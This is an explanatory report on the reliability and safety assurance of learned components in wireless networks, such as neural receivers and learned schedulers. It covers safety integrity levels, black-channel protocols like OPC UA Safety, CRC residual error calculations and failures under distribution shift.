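# Learned communication components in safety-critical and mission-critical systems: reliability risks and assurance requirements

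## What is a learned communication component, and when does safety depend on it?

A learned communication component is any part of a communication system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules written by engineers. Such a component may decode radio signals, forecast how a link will change over the next few milliseconds, choose which device transmits when, compress images before they are sent, or reconfigure the network after a fault. For most of the history of digital radio, engineers derived receivers from equations for how radio waves spread, and programmed what a base station should do when traffic rises or a link fades. Over roughly the last decade, researchers and, more recently, equipment makers have begun to replace some of those rules with trained models.

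Most of the traffic on these networks can be lost without harm, as when a video call freezes and recovers. But losing a stop command for a machine, a control signal for a remotely driven vehicle, a railway signalling message or an emergency call can cause harm. For these messages, how much a faulty learned component matters depends on its role in delivering them and on what the receiving equipment does when a message is late, missing or wrong.

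### One message, from a stop button to a robot

In a hypothetical factory, a worker walks around a robot arm with a handheld panel. Every 10 milliseconds, the panel sends a short safety message over a private 5G network, a mobile network that the factory runs for its own use. An ordinary message means that the robot may keep moving. When the worker presses the stop button, the next message is a stop command. If the robot receives no valid message for longer than a fixed limit, called its survival time, it stops on its own. The base station processes the panel's signal with a neural receiver, a neural network that estimates the transmitted bits from the received radio signal.

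A stop command fits in a few bytes, so a learned codec would add nothing, but it can shrink larger messages such as images. *6G AI-Driven Air Interface* (Farhadi, Banerjee et al., 2025) sets out the views of Hexa-X-II, the European flagship project on sixth-generation mobile networks, and includes the example of a car that sends pictures of traffic signs to another car. A neural encoder in the first car compresses the picture, and a neural decoder in the second rebuilds it and classifies the sign. This is an example of semantic communication, in which the sender transmits what the receiver needs for its task and a model fills in the rest.

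Next, the base station's scheduler assigns the panel time and spectrum and chooses how densely to pack bits into them. If radio conditions are worse than the scheduler assumed, the transmission fails and the panel must resend the data, which adds delay; if they are better, some capacity goes unused. Rule-based schedulers adjust their choices based on recent successes and failures, while a learned scheduler forecasts the conditions.

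The radio signal then reflects off machines and walls, so several overlapping copies reach the base station. For one narrow slice of spectrum, engineers write y = hx + n, where x is the value sent, h is the effect of the channel (the path through the room), n is noise and y is the value received. The panel's signal includes pilot symbols whose values the base station already knows, so a conventional receiver can estimate h at those points as y/x (channel estimation). It uses the estimate to undo most of the channel's effect on the remaining values (equalisation), then calculates for each bit how likely a 1 is compared with a 0 (demapping, the last step of demodulation). The result is a log-likelihood ratio, ln(P(1)/P(0)), whose sign gives the more likely bit and whose size gives the confidence. An error-correcting decoder rebuilds the data from these ratios, and a cyclic redundancy check,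 a short code attached to the message, detects nearly all of the remaining corruption.

A neural receiver replaces the middle of that chain. In the best-known design, as described in Elnashar's *When Does a Neural Receiver Help?* (2026), a single network reads the whole grid of received values for one time slot and outputs the log-likelihood ratios directly, with no separate estimation, equalisation or demapping. A conventional decoder then processes the ratios. In Elnashar's simulated link, each slot carries 10,504 data bits, which error-correction coding expands to 16,224, and the network must output one ratio for each coded bit. The main advantage is that a trained network can pick up effects that the equations leave out, such as distortion in a cheap amplifier. Elnashar is most concerned about silent failure, in which the ratios look normal and confident but are wrong.

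Receivers vary widely in how much of their design is learned. *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System* (Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues, 2026) compared three designs on recordings from a 5G testbed at ETH Zurich. The largest was almost entirely neural, with about 440,000 trained parameters. Another kept the conventional steps and used a network of about 2,500 parameters to refine the channel estimate. The smallest was a classical receiver with 30 tunable parameters. All three fit the definition of a learned component, but the smallest would surely be the easiest for a safety assessor to examine.

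The message crosses the factory's core network from the base station and goes out by radio again to the robot. The base station needs to know the channel to the robot to aim its antennas, so the robot's modem measures the channel and reports it. These reports grow large when there are many antennas and become outdated as machinery moves. Farhadi and colleagues found that learned compression cut the reporting traffic by 30 to 70 percent compared with the scheme in the current standard. In their tests with channel reports nine time slots old, a learned predictor also gave an 11 percent increase in the data rate that the link could sustain nine times out of ten. Models can also help choose the beam.

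Network management software sits above all of this. It sets transmit power, moves traffic between cells, rolls out updates and restarts equipment. Although it never handles the stop command itself, it affects the network that the command has to cross, and operators are handing more of this work to AI.

### Three kinds of dependence

A system can depend on a learned component to carry a message, supply its content, or run the network that carries it.

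The neural receiver, the channel predictor and the scheduler help deliver messages. When one of them goes wrong, the message usually arrives late, fails its checks or does not arrive. Industry has long experience with bad links, and its safety protocols already treat the network as an untrusted "black channel" and put all the safety checks at its two ends.

In the traffic-sign codec, the model supplies content, so the second car can end up with the wrong speed limit even if every transmitted bit arrives intact. A check on the bits cannot detect this error because it enters when the decoder rebuilds the picture.

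A network manager that changes a setting for a whole factory can affect every link at once, including a backup link that engineers added in case the main one failed. A wrong setting can therefore affect far more messages than a receiver that misreads one slot, although many wrong settings will only slow the network down.

### Safety-critical and mission-critical

A system is safety-critical if its failure can injure or kill people or cause serious damage. The robot's stop command is safety-critical because a worker may be standing within reach of the arm.

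A system is mission-critical if its failure stops an essential operation, whether or not it directly endangers anyone. One example is the EU Critical Communication System. According to IEEE Techblog's *Ericsson's Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*, the European Commission proposed it on September 30, 2026 to connect police, firefighters and medical services across 31 countries and gradually move them from narrowband radio to broadband technologies such as 5G. The European Parliament and Council must still approve it, and the Commission expects countries to start connecting from 2030. If such a network failed, emergency services would lose a tool they cannot easily do without, but whether anyone was hurt would depend on the emergencies under way at the time.

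Writers on wireless networks often blur the terms "mission-critical" and "safety-critical". *Dependable Connectivity for Industrial Wireless Communication Networks* (Mahmood, López and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses "mission-critical" for autonomous driving and remote surgery, where lives are at stake. The distinction is worth keeping because a mission-critical service needs evidence that it stays up, while a safety-critical one needs evidence that people stay unharmed, which sometimes requires shutting it down.

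### Safety functions and integrity levels

Engineers have a well-developed discipline for this, called functional safety. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines it as the safety that active systems based on electrical, electronic or programmable technology achieve by responding to hazardous situations. The unit of analysis is the safety function, an action that brings equipment to a safe state or keeps it there. For the robot, the safety function is the emergency stop and the safe state is standing still.

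A risk analysis determines how dependable a safety function must be. Under the international standard IEC 61508, this requirement is a safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 (least demanding) to 4. Road vehicles have a separate scale, ASIL A to D. For functions that act rarely, at most about once a year, the measure is the probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, including the robot's stream of safety messages, the measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. The automation manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs describes SIL 1 as at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each further level is ten times stricter.

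| Level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | At most one dangerous failure in | In years of continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours | about 11 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours | about 114 |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours | about 1,140 |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 100 million hours | about 11,400 |

The panel sends 360,000 messages an hour. Suppose that the stop function has to meet SIL 3, that each message has a small, independent chance of causing a dangerous failure, and that nothing else ever fails. Then the chance per message has to stay below 10⁻⁷ divided by 360,000, or about 2.8 × 10⁻¹³ (fewer than three in ten trillion). In practice, the sensors, logic and brakes account for most of that allowance, so the communication link gets much less.

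The figure is less prohibitive than it looks, for two reasons. First, PFH counts only dangerous failures, so it excludes a lost message that safely stops the robot. Second, a SIL applies to the whole safety function, from the button to the brakes, rather than to the neural receiver alone. A function can therefore in principle reach SIL 3 over a poor link if the parts at either end detect the link's errors.

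The arithmetic is also weak because it treats failures as random events with a stable rate, which suits a relay that wears out. Lundteigen separates these from systematic faults, which are mistakes built into a design that reliability calculations cannot always include. A trained network's errors look more like systematic faults, because the network produces the same wrong output every time it receives the same input with the same settings. How often that input occurs depends on the factory, not the network.

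When programmable controllers began to replace hardwired relays in the 1980s, Lundteigen recounts, many specialists objected that software was less transparent, that its faults could stay hidden until unusual conditions triggered them, and that people could change it too easily. These objections all apply to neural networks today. The first edition of IEC 61508, in 1998, gave industry an agreed way to build and check safety software, and programmable safety controllers are now ordinary. That is some reason for optimism about learned components, but the change took more than a decade and depended on methods for inspecting written code.

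### When stopping is not safe

The robot can stop if it loses the link. Mahmood and colleagues describe the usual arrangement in industrial control, in which a controller sends an actuator updates at fixed intervals. The actuator tolerates a certain number of late or missing updates, but beyond that limit it must enter a safe state, and production halts. Losing the link therefore costs money, but the danger arises when the robot should stop and doesn't, for instance because it has accepted an old "keep moving" message as a new one. If the designer shortens the survival time, which is how long the actuator can run without a valid update, the robot stops sooner after a real fault but also makes more unnecessary stops.

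An aircraft cannot stop in flight. A vehicle at 100 kilometres per hour covers about 28 metres every second, and braking hard in a fast lane because the control link dropped out may cause the collision that the safety function should prevent. For such systems, losing the link is itself a hazard, so keeping it up is a safety requirement unless the vehicle can finish the manoeuvre without it. A neural receiver whose error rate is acceptable in the factory could therefore be unacceptable in the car.

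Much equipment falls somewhere in between. Mahmood and colleagues note that an enforced halt can create hazards in high-stakes settings, so the assumption that stopping is safe needs checking case by case.

### What is in use in 2026

Learned scheduling is already a commercial product. In June 2026, the equipment maker Ericsson began selling a subscription that puts trained models into base stations and radios for link adaptation, beamforming and positioning (*The RAN gets smarter*, 2026; the RAN, or radio access network, is the part of the network that connects to devices by radio). Ericsson claims up to 20 percent higher download throughput and more than 15 "deployments and trials". IEEE Techblog's *AI-RAN and Agentic AI get real* (2026) overstates this as more than 15 live deployments, since Ericsson's count includes trials.

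AI of this kind nonetheless runs on about 60,000 network nodes, according to an Ericsson estimate that IEEE Techblog reported in its later article. The article also found that published figures for the gains differ, with 20 to 25 percent in one account from Ericsson's technology chief and around 10 percent in another report. The lower figure matches the results of large-scale trials on live T-Mobile traffic that Ericsson (2026) described in May. In those trials, a neural network that predicts radio conditions raised spectral efficiency, the data carried per unit of spectrum, by close to 10 percent over rule-based methods. AT&T and Verizon also report measurable gains, according to *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026).

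Network management is moving the same way. Blackman (2026), in *AI-RAN cases start to stack (Telco Diary)*, reports that Rakuten Mobile and T-Mobile use closed-loop automation, which measures the network and acts on the result within limits that people have set.

All these results concern average performance on public networks. A 10 percent gain in throughput is little evidence about the rare delivery failures that matter for a safety function.

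The mobile standards so far use machine learning in a few places. *38.300 v19.3.0*, from the standards body 3GPP, lists three features in its overview of AI for the 5G air interface: beam management, prediction of channel conditions, and positioning. It does not list neural receivers. Manufacturers can still use them, since they are largely free to design their own receivers, but a buyer cannot point to a common specification for one.

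Neural receivers remain a research subject. In *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026) trained them further on signals recorded in a small laboratory, on a large office floor and outdoors at high mobility. This tuning halved the block error rate, the share of data blocks that the receiver cannot decode. In a follow-up, Wiesmayr and colleagues chose test recordings on which a strong conventional receiver lost about 10 percent of blocks. On the office floor, tuning cut the losses of the 2,500-parameter neural receiver from 46 percent to 24 percent, still far more than the conventional receiver lost. A conventional design that used channel statistics suited to the site had the lowest error rate in the study.

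Those tests ran offline on recordings. *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven Site-Specific Neural Receiver* (2026) reports a live test in an indoor corridor. Researchers put a neural receiver on the base-station side of a small radio testbed and moved the user terminal between five positions, one with a clear line of sight and four without. This is progress from simulation, but a corridor is very different from a factory hall full of moving steel.

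Neural-receiver research is still some way from safety use. Wiesmayr and colleagues worked at an error rate of about one block in ten on the first attempt, which is normal for mobile broadband, where failed blocks are sent again. Mahmood and colleagues put the tolerable error rate for industrial motion control as low as one in a billion, with a delay of half a millisecond, which leaves little time for second attempts. Factories still mostly use cables for this kind of traffic. None of the neural-receiver studies connects its receiver to a certified safety function.

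## Can a safety system use a network it does not trust?

Engineers have used the black channel principle to send safety messages over ordinary, uncertified networks since the late 1990s. The principle is also the best argument that a neural receiver or a learned scheduler needs no safety certificate of its own. IEC's *Industrial communication networks* (2024), the current edition of IEC 61784-3, defines a black channel as a communication system in which at least one element lacks evidence of design or validation under IEC 61508. Both an office network switch and a base station with a neural receiver fit that definition.

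### The case for leaving the network uncertified

If the certified devices at both ends respond to every network fault by discarding the message or making a safe stop, safety does not depend on the network's inner workings. Doebbert, Beuster and colleagues (2022), in *Testbed for Functional Safety-Relevant Wireless Communication Based on IO-Link Wireless and 5G*, point out that this suits radio well, because engineers rarely know in detail how a channel behaves when it varies with time and frequency. The same reasoning applies to a neural network with 440,000 parameters, because engineers rarely know in detail what it has learned.

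One such protocol, OPC UA Safety, adds a layer of safety checks to OPC UA, a common standard for exchanging data between industrial machines. It became an international standard in February 2025 with IEC's *OPC Unified Architecture* (2025). The OPC Foundation, the industry body behind it, lists the network faults that the safety layer has to catch, including interference, hardware failures and "systematic malfunctions" of ordinary hardware and software. A badly trained receiver is a systematic malfunction of software. Because the safety layer has to catch these faults, the Foundation exempts the ordinary network from any further functional safety assessment.

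This approach also has a long track record. PROFIsafe, a protocol of the same family, first appeared in 1998, and its user organisation counted almost 22 million devices on the market by 2023. Factories can run it unchanged over copper, optical fibre or Wi-Fi. An assessor who accepts Wi-Fi in this role would need a specific reason to reject a neural receiver.

The exemption covers only the network. The IEC warns that adding a safety protocol to a standard device does not make it a safety device, so the stop panel and the robot's safety controller still need full certification.

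### How the checks work

In OPC UA Safety, the receiving device asks for each message. In the hypothetical factory, the robot's safety controller would ask and the handheld panel would answer:

1. The controller starts a timer, adds one to a counter called the monitoring number, and sends a request with that number and its own identifier.
2. The panel copies both into its reply, adds its own identifiers and the state of the stop button, calculates a 32-bit CRC over the whole reply, and sends it.
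3. The controller recalculates the CRC, then compares the identifiers and the monitoring number with the values it expects.
4. If everything matches before the timer runs out, the robot acts on the state of the button. If the timer runs out first, the controller substitutes fail-safe values.

The fail-safe values are zeros by default, so the designer would normally let zero mean "stop" and one mean "you may move".

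| Network error | Example in the factory | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | The reply never arrives | Timeout and monitoring number |
| Delay | The reply arrives after the robot should have stopped | Timeout |
| Repetition | An old "keep moving" reply arrives again | Monitoring number |
| Wrong order | Two replies swap places | Monitoring number |
| Misrouting | The reply comes from another robot's panel | Identifiers |
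| Corruption | Bits change on the way | CRC |

Requesting each message also lets the controller detect a delay that grows slowly. Suppose the panel instead sent a message every 10 milliseconds without being asked, and a scheduler let the queue of messages grow a little each second. The robot would still receive a message every 10 milliseconds, but each would be older than the last, and a stop command would wait at the back of the queue. With a request and a reply, the controller measures the whole round trip on its own clock, so the growing delay eventually trips the timer. This matters for learned schedulers, which could plausibly cause such a drift without losing any messages.

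This approach makes the system slower to respond. The Foundation limits the communication part of the response time to twice the timeout plus one controller cycle. Occasional long network delays therefore make it harder to choose a timeout that is short enough for a fast emergency stop but long enough to avoid unnecessary ones.

### How often does an error get through?

No CRC detects every corrupted message. A 32-bit code has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a thoroughly scrambled message still matches its code with a probability of about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰. Some error patterns are slightly more likely to pass. The OPC Foundation's *Constraints on the calculation of system characteristics* gives an upper bound of 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the conditional residual error probability, which is the chance that a message passes the CRC given that it contains an error. The bound comes from a numerical evaluation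 of this particular code across all relevant message lengths and bit error rates. The Foundation also shows message lengths at which the probability is several orders of magnitude higher, so the bound cannot be assumed to hold for other 32-bit CRCs or message lengths.

The next step is to limit how many errors the controller tolerates. It discards the first bad message and requests it again. If another bad message arrives within a set interval, the controller switches to fail-safe values until a person acknowledges the fault. With an interval of 60 minutes, a robot that is still running has had at most about one error an hour, so the rate of undetected errors is at most about 1 × 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. The OPC Foundation's *PFH and PFD values of a logical safety communication link* lists three settings, which the table compares with the upper PFH limit for each level.

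| Interval between errors | Errors per hour, at most | Undetected errors per hour | Allowed up to | PFH limit for that level | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 10 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.4% |
| 60 minutes | 1 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 0.4% |
| 600 minutes | 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.4% |

At the SIL 3 setting, that is one undetected error in 2.5 billion hours, or about 285,000 years, for each connection. The error rate for a safety function with several connections is the sum of their rates. According to Doebbert and colleagues, IEC 61784-3 recommends that communication use no more than one percent of the PFH limit, and all three settings meet this.

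The CRC could not achieve these figures alone. If all 360,000 hourly messages in the factory arrived corrupted and the robot kept running, the CRC would miss about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ errors an hour, more than ten times the limit for SIL 1. The rule about repeated errors prevents this by stopping the robot long before the errors accumulate.

For learned components, the most useful property of this scheme is that the result does not depend on how often the receiver fails. Nobody can predict that rate for a neural network in a new factory. A receiver that fails often makes the robot useless, but it does not use up the safety budget.

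For some products, the claimed failure rate depends on network traffic. In a data sheet for a safety module, the automation manufacturer B&R lists the probability of dangerous failure per hour as "negligible" for its wired openSAFETY link and as below 10⁻¹⁴ times the number of packets per hour for the wireless version. At 360,000 packets an hour, the wireless bound is 3.6 × 10⁻⁹, which is still only 3.6 percent of the SIL 3 limit.

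The OPC UA result also depends on the errors having roughly the form assumed in the 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ figure, and on the controller detecting the errors it is meant to count.

### Do a learned receiver's errors have the right shape?

*Some comments about CRC selection for the 5G NR specification* (2021) explains that a CRC misses an error only when the pattern of flipped bits is itself a valid codeword, meaning a bit string that passes the check. A 32-bit CRC therefore catches any burst of errors up to 32 bits long. Whether it catches a longer error pattern depends on which bits are flipped.

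The traditional assumption is the binary symmetric channel, in which every bit flips independently with the same probability p. If n is the length of the message and A_w is the number of undetectable patterns with exactly w flipped bits, then

P(undetected) = Σ A_w · p^w · (1 − p)^(n−w)

with the sum running over all w from 1 to n. Doebbert and colleagues report that IEC 61784-3 uses p = 0.01 unless the designer can prove a lower value.

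*Frames in Outdoor 802.11 WLANs Provide a Hybrid Binary-Symmetric/Packet-Erasure Channel* (2012) found that corrupted Wi-Fi frames in outdoor measurements behaved much as if their bits had flipped independently. Encryption removes this independence. With a typical block cipher, one flipped bit in the encrypted text leaves about half the bits in a 128-bit block wrong after decryption, far more than one in a hundred.

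This was a main reason why, in 2022, Schiller, Judd and colleagues, in *Enhancement of safety communication model*, added a second kind of error, the uniformly distributed segment. This is a stretch of neighbouring bits in which every error pattern is equally likely. They showed that engineers could keep their existing method of calculation, with a wider range of p. In an amendment published in April 2024, the IEC (2024) adopted the combined model as guidance. In simplified notation, it is

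R ≤ R₁ · (1 − f) + R₂ · f

where f is the probability of a fault that scrambles a segment, R₁ is the worst residual error probability for isolated flips, and R₂ is the worst for any p up to 0.5. The IEC now considers the old assumption insufficiently conservative unless the designer shows that the network produces only independent flips. Its list of exceptions includes errors that occur before symbol decoding, error correction or decompression, and a neural receiver sits before error correction.

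OPC UA Safety tolerates the change well. The Foundation had already evaluated its code for p up to 0.5, so R₁ and R₂ both stay below 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the result does not depend on f, the frequency with which the receiver scrambles a segment.

Whether a learned receiver's errors fit even this wider model depends on its design. In the usual design, a conventional decoder still follows the neural network. When that decoder fails, it tends to choose a wrong codeword of its own error-correcting code, so the errors have a structure. *Convolutional-Code-Specific CRC Code Design* (2015) calculates the undetected error rate for one family of codes by listing the decoder's possible error patterns and removing those that the CRC detects. The rate depends on the combination of convolutional code and CRC. Putting a neural receiver in front of the decoder probably changes the decoder's failure rate more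 than its error patterns, in which case the existing models would be about as good for the new receiver as for the old one.

A learned decoder needs more care, though the evidence is not alarming. *Communication Algorithms via Deep Learning* (2018) tested a neural decoder trained on bursts of interference by placing one burst in the middle of a 100-symbol codeword. Errors clustered around the burst for both the neural decoder and a standard algorithm, but the standard algorithm was more overconfident and its errors spread further in later rounds of decoding. The segments in the newer model represent clusters like these.

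Neither model covers a decoder that is biased towards valid messages. Lugosch (2018), in *Learning from the Syndrome*, trained neural decoders with a penalty for any output that was not a valid codeword. This is sensible for the error-correcting code, since it doesn't require knowing what was sent and could let a decoder adapt while in use. But a decoder trained with the same penalty on the safety CRC would learn to output wrong messages that pass the check. The figure of one in 4.3 billion would then no longer hold, because it assumes that errors are independent of the CRC.

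The calculation also treats each error as independent, but a receiver may keep making the same pattern of errors. Whether a CRC catches a pattern does not depend on the message, so it will catch a repeated pattern either every time or never. The CRC is very unlikely to miss a pattern that arose without reference to the code, but if it does, it will miss every recurrence.

None of these studies measured how often errors from a neural receiver pass a safety CRC. Testing could not directly confirm a rate near 10⁻¹⁰, because that would take billions of corrupted messages, but it could show whether the errors cluster, repeat or tend to produce valid codewords. That would be enough to expose a serious mismatch between the errors and the CRC.

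### Why the network must leave the safety code alone

Modern decoders often produce a list of likely messages, then use a CRC to choose among them. This standard technique is called list decoding. *CRC-Aided List Decoding of Convolutional and Polar Codes for Short Messages* (2022) gives an example from the 5G broadcast channel, where a 24-bit CRC helps to recover a 32-bit message. Because the network adds that CRC itself, it can use it for any purpose.

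Choosing by CRC weakens the CRC as an error detector. Suppose that the right message is missing from a list of L candidates and that each wrong one passes the check with probability q. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − q)^L ≈ L · q

as long as L · q is small. With a thousand candidates, a wrong message has a thousand chances to get through. *CRC-Aided List Decoding of Convolutional Codes in the Short Blocklength Regime* (2021) includes a proof, for one family of codes, that the undetected error probability is lowest when the decoder considers only one candidate. In the simulations of *Design, Performance, and Complexity of CRC-Aided List Decoding of Convolutional and Polar* (2023), almost all errors went undetected once the list was long and the CRC had only 11 bits. With the 24-bit CRC from 5G, the researchers saw no undetected errors in 300 failures. That is reassuring for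 broadband, but 300 failures cannot rule out a rate of one percent.

The same work notes that a second CRC restores much of the protection. In a black channel, the safety CRC is that second check, provided that the network does not use it as well. A designer might want the network to use it, since the safety message's 32 extra bits of redundancy could help recover a weak signal. The table shows how this would affect protection at SIL 3, still assuming one error per hour.

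| Candidates tested against the safety CRC | Undetected errors per hour, up to | Share of the SIL 3 limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.4% |
| 3 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2% |
| 32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 13% |
| 1,024 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 410% |

Three candidates are enough to exceed the recommended one percent. The actual situation would be worse, because the network would forward only messages that pass the check. The controller would detect hardly any errors, so the rule that stops the robot after a second error would never apply. If the right message were missing from a list of 1,024 once per thousand transmissions, the factory's network would handle 360 such lists an hour. Up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ corrupted messages an hour would then pass the CRC, or about one every nine months.

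That figure is a worst case, because the controller also checks the identifiers and the monitoring number, and many wrong candidates would fail those checks. But the official calculation does not include those checks, and a candidate that differs from the real message only in the button state and the CRC would pass them.

The Foundation's list of assumptions places no restriction on the CRCs or retries inside the network and does not mention this kind of misuse. Presumably nobody expected a network to read the safety code. A learned receiver makes the problem more likely, because training could produce it. An engineer who rewarded the receiver whenever the safety layer accepted a message would, perhaps unknowingly, be training it to satisfy the safety CRC.

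Encrypting the safety message between the two ends would largely prevent this, since the radio network could no longer read the safety CRC. The product manual should also prohibit using the safety CRC for decoding or training. The IEC's 2024 amendment recommends that manuals state any conditions the network has to meet, such as the maximum number of devices.

### What tests over wireless links have measured

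Wireless emergency stops already exist as prototypes. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (2024) describes one similar to the factory example, which uses a counter, an address, a CRC and encryption. Its designers assumed bit error rates of up to 0.5, the rate at which received bits carry no information.

The newest measurements come from Beuster, Doebbert and Scholl (2026), in *Converging Safety and Security*. They built a control chain from a wireless sensor to a programmable controller and ran OPC UA Safety over Ethernet, Wi-Fi 6 and a private 5G network. They tested each configuration for 10,000 communication cycles in an ordinary office with other Wi-Fi networks active. The results below cover four levels of security, all with the safety layer switched on.

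| Network | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ethernet | about 4 ms | 8 to 10 ms |
| Wi-Fi 6 | 5 to 6 ms | 73 to 90 ms |
| Private 5G | 27 to 31 ms | 52 to 61 ms |

Wi-Fi was much faster on average, but 5G had the shorter maximum delay, which determines the timeout. A timeout of 65 milliseconds would have covered every 5G delay in the test, while Wi-Fi would have needed about 90. Without the safety layer, the 5G delay averaged 15 milliseconds, and the layer's request-and-reply pattern nearly doubled that. A network this slow could not complete a request and a reply every 10 milliseconds, as the hypothetical stop panel would need.

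Beuster and colleagues describe the 5G delay as bounded, but 10,000 cycles are too few to establish that. At the sensor's rate of one sample every 50 milliseconds, 10,000 cycles cover a little over eight minutes of operation. Even if none of those delays exceeded the timeout, the true rate of timeouts could be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or roughly 20 unnecessary stops an hour. The study measured timing but not undetected errors, and it did not examine any learned component.

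*Towards Functional Safety in Dynamic Distributed Systems* (Dahlhaus, Moerman and colleagues, 2024) reports hour-long tests of PROFIsafe over Wi-Fi. The link sometimes broke down completely when safety messages shared time slots with other traffic. With reserved slots, the breakdowns stopped and few messages were late. This is good evidence that scheduling matters, and a learned scheduler would have to preserve those reservations.

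Their safety figures are less convincing. They report PFH values between 8.9 × 10⁻⁶ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the reserved slots and label them all SIL 2, although their own table shows that SIL 2 requires a PFH below 10⁻⁶. One hour of testing could not establish such rates anyway. They also appear to have counted late or lost messages. These would make a PROFIsafe machine stop, which is a failure of availability that PFH does not include.

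### What the checks leave unprotected

The black channel approach protects the integrity of messages and stops the machine when a message is late. If a robot is safe when stationary, its neural receiver, channel predictor and scheduler can therefore remain uncertified, as long as none of them generates or checks the safety CRC. Railway signalling over open networks relies on the same reasoning, under the standard EN 50159.

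Checks at the ends of a link do nothing for availability because they cannot make a message arrive. The OPC Foundation treats duplicate network paths as an optional way to keep the machine running. The exemption for the network therefore does not hold for a vehicle that cannot stop safely without its link.

Attempts to improve availability can also weaken the separation that the argument depends on. Dahlhaus and colleagues propose a "grey channel", in which the system monitors the network and continually adjusts network and safety settings together. This may well prevent unnecessary stops. But if a learned predictor helped to set the timeout, a wrong prediction could delay the emergency stop, so the predictor would need its own safety evidence.

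The protocol's checks also cannot correct content that was wrong before the sender attached the CRC. If a camera's model misses a person and reports an empty work area, the protocol will deliver that report intact and on time. Nor can the checks correct errors that a learned codec introduces when it rebuilds the content after the CRC check. The protocol protects data only between the two CRC calculations, so a model that creates or changes safety data before the first or after the second needs its own evidence.

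## How do learned receivers, predictors and schedulers fail?

The best-documented failures of learned radio components come from distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it is used. Training adjusts a network to perform well on its examples but does little to constrain its output on other inputs. On unfamiliar input, the network may work as well as before, lose some accuracy or produce nonsense, and a good score on familiar data does not show which will happen.

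### A receiver that fails without raising an alarm

Elnashar tested a public neural receiver with 1.23 million parameters, which the software company MathWorks distributes with its 5G tools. Its training data covered several standard channel models, terminals moving at up to about 150 kilometres per hour, and slots with one or two pilot symbols. Elnashar kept the trained weights fixed and changed one condition at a time from a baseline simulated link, which gave 16 scenarios. Each scenario ran at 11 signal-to-noise ratios from −2 to 18 decibels (dB), with 200 slots at each ratio. A receiver's score is the ratio at which it loses 10 percent of its blocks. A score 2 dB lower means the receiver needs about 37 percent less signal power.

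| Scenario | Conventional receiver | Neural receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Echoes spread over 30 nanoseconds | 14.2 dB | 12.3 dB |
| Echoes spread over 100 nanoseconds | 12.3 dB | 10.3 dB |
| Doppler shift of 200 Hz | 12.5 dB | 11.6 dB |
| Ten further scenarios | 4.5 to 10.5 dB | the same, within 0.1 dB |
| Simpler modulation (QPSK) | 0.4 dB | 2.3 dB |
| Three pilot symbols per slot | 6.4 dB | never reached 10% |
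| Doppler shift of 500 Hz | never reached 10% | 12.4 dB |

The gains are approximate because the tested ratios were 2 dB apart. Nearly every threshold lies just above a tested value, so a gain or loss of 2 dB is a single step between tested ratios. This spacing does not affect the two cases in which a receiver never reached the target.

The neural receiver lost every block at every tested signal-to-noise ratio from 4 dB upward when slots had three pilot symbols, a valid 5G setting that was absent from its training data. A third pilot gives a receiver more information about the channel, so the task should, if anything, have become easier. The conventional receiver lost no blocks at 8 dB.

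The receiver's output looked normal, with the right number of log-likelihood ratios, all of the usual size. But about 7 percent of them favoured the wrong bit at odds of more than four to one, even when the signal was strong. That is enough to ruin a block, because if 7 percent of the bits flip at random and nothing indicates which ones, no code with as little redundancy as this link's can reliably recover the data.

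Elnashar defines a silent failure as one in which the output looks normal, no numerical errors occur, and the block error rate is catastrophically worse than a conventional receiver's. Checks on the format or size of the network's output would not detect such a failure. The same receiver fails visibly on 64-QAM, a modulation with six bits per symbol. It has only four outputs per symbol, so the software stops with an error.

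The failure becomes detectable at the next step, when the decoder cannot recover the block from the ratios and the CRC fails. The base station detects the lost block but not the cause. In the hypothetical factory, the robot would stop. Resending the message would not help, because every slot with that pilot pattern fails in the same way. Every other panel using the pattern would also lose its connection, and a backup link through a second base station with the same model would fail too.

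Elnashar treats the pilot pattern as the terminal's choice, but in 5G the network normally configures it. An operator who knew about this failure could therefore avoid the pattern. However, the receiver's scores on the other 15 scenarios gave no sign that it would fail completely on this one.

At a Doppler shift of 500 Hz, the frequency change caused by a vehicle moving at about 150 kilometres per hour, the conventional receiver failed. It estimates the channel by drawing straight lines between pilots, but at that speed the channel can go through half a cycle within a one-millisecond slot, and a straight line no longer fits, however strong the signal. The neural receiver needed 12.4 dB, the same as an ideal receiver with perfect knowledge of the channel. Elnashar's conclusion lists this case as a failure of the neural receiver, which contradicts the results. The case is evidence that a learned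 receiver can outperform a conventional one. Since 500 Hz was at the edge of the training range, it is not evidence that a learned receiver can handle conditions outside that range.

### When the channel drifts

Channel conditions can also move outside the training range gradually, as when a user walks from an office into a large hall. Obeed and Jian (2026), in *Learning During Detection*, simulated this by varying the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive. Their neural receiver clearly beat a conventional one at the delay spreads it was trained on, 40 to 50 nanoseconds. At 450 to 500 nanoseconds, its bit error rate after decoding rose from about 5 in a million to 3 in 100 at the same signal-to-noise ratio.

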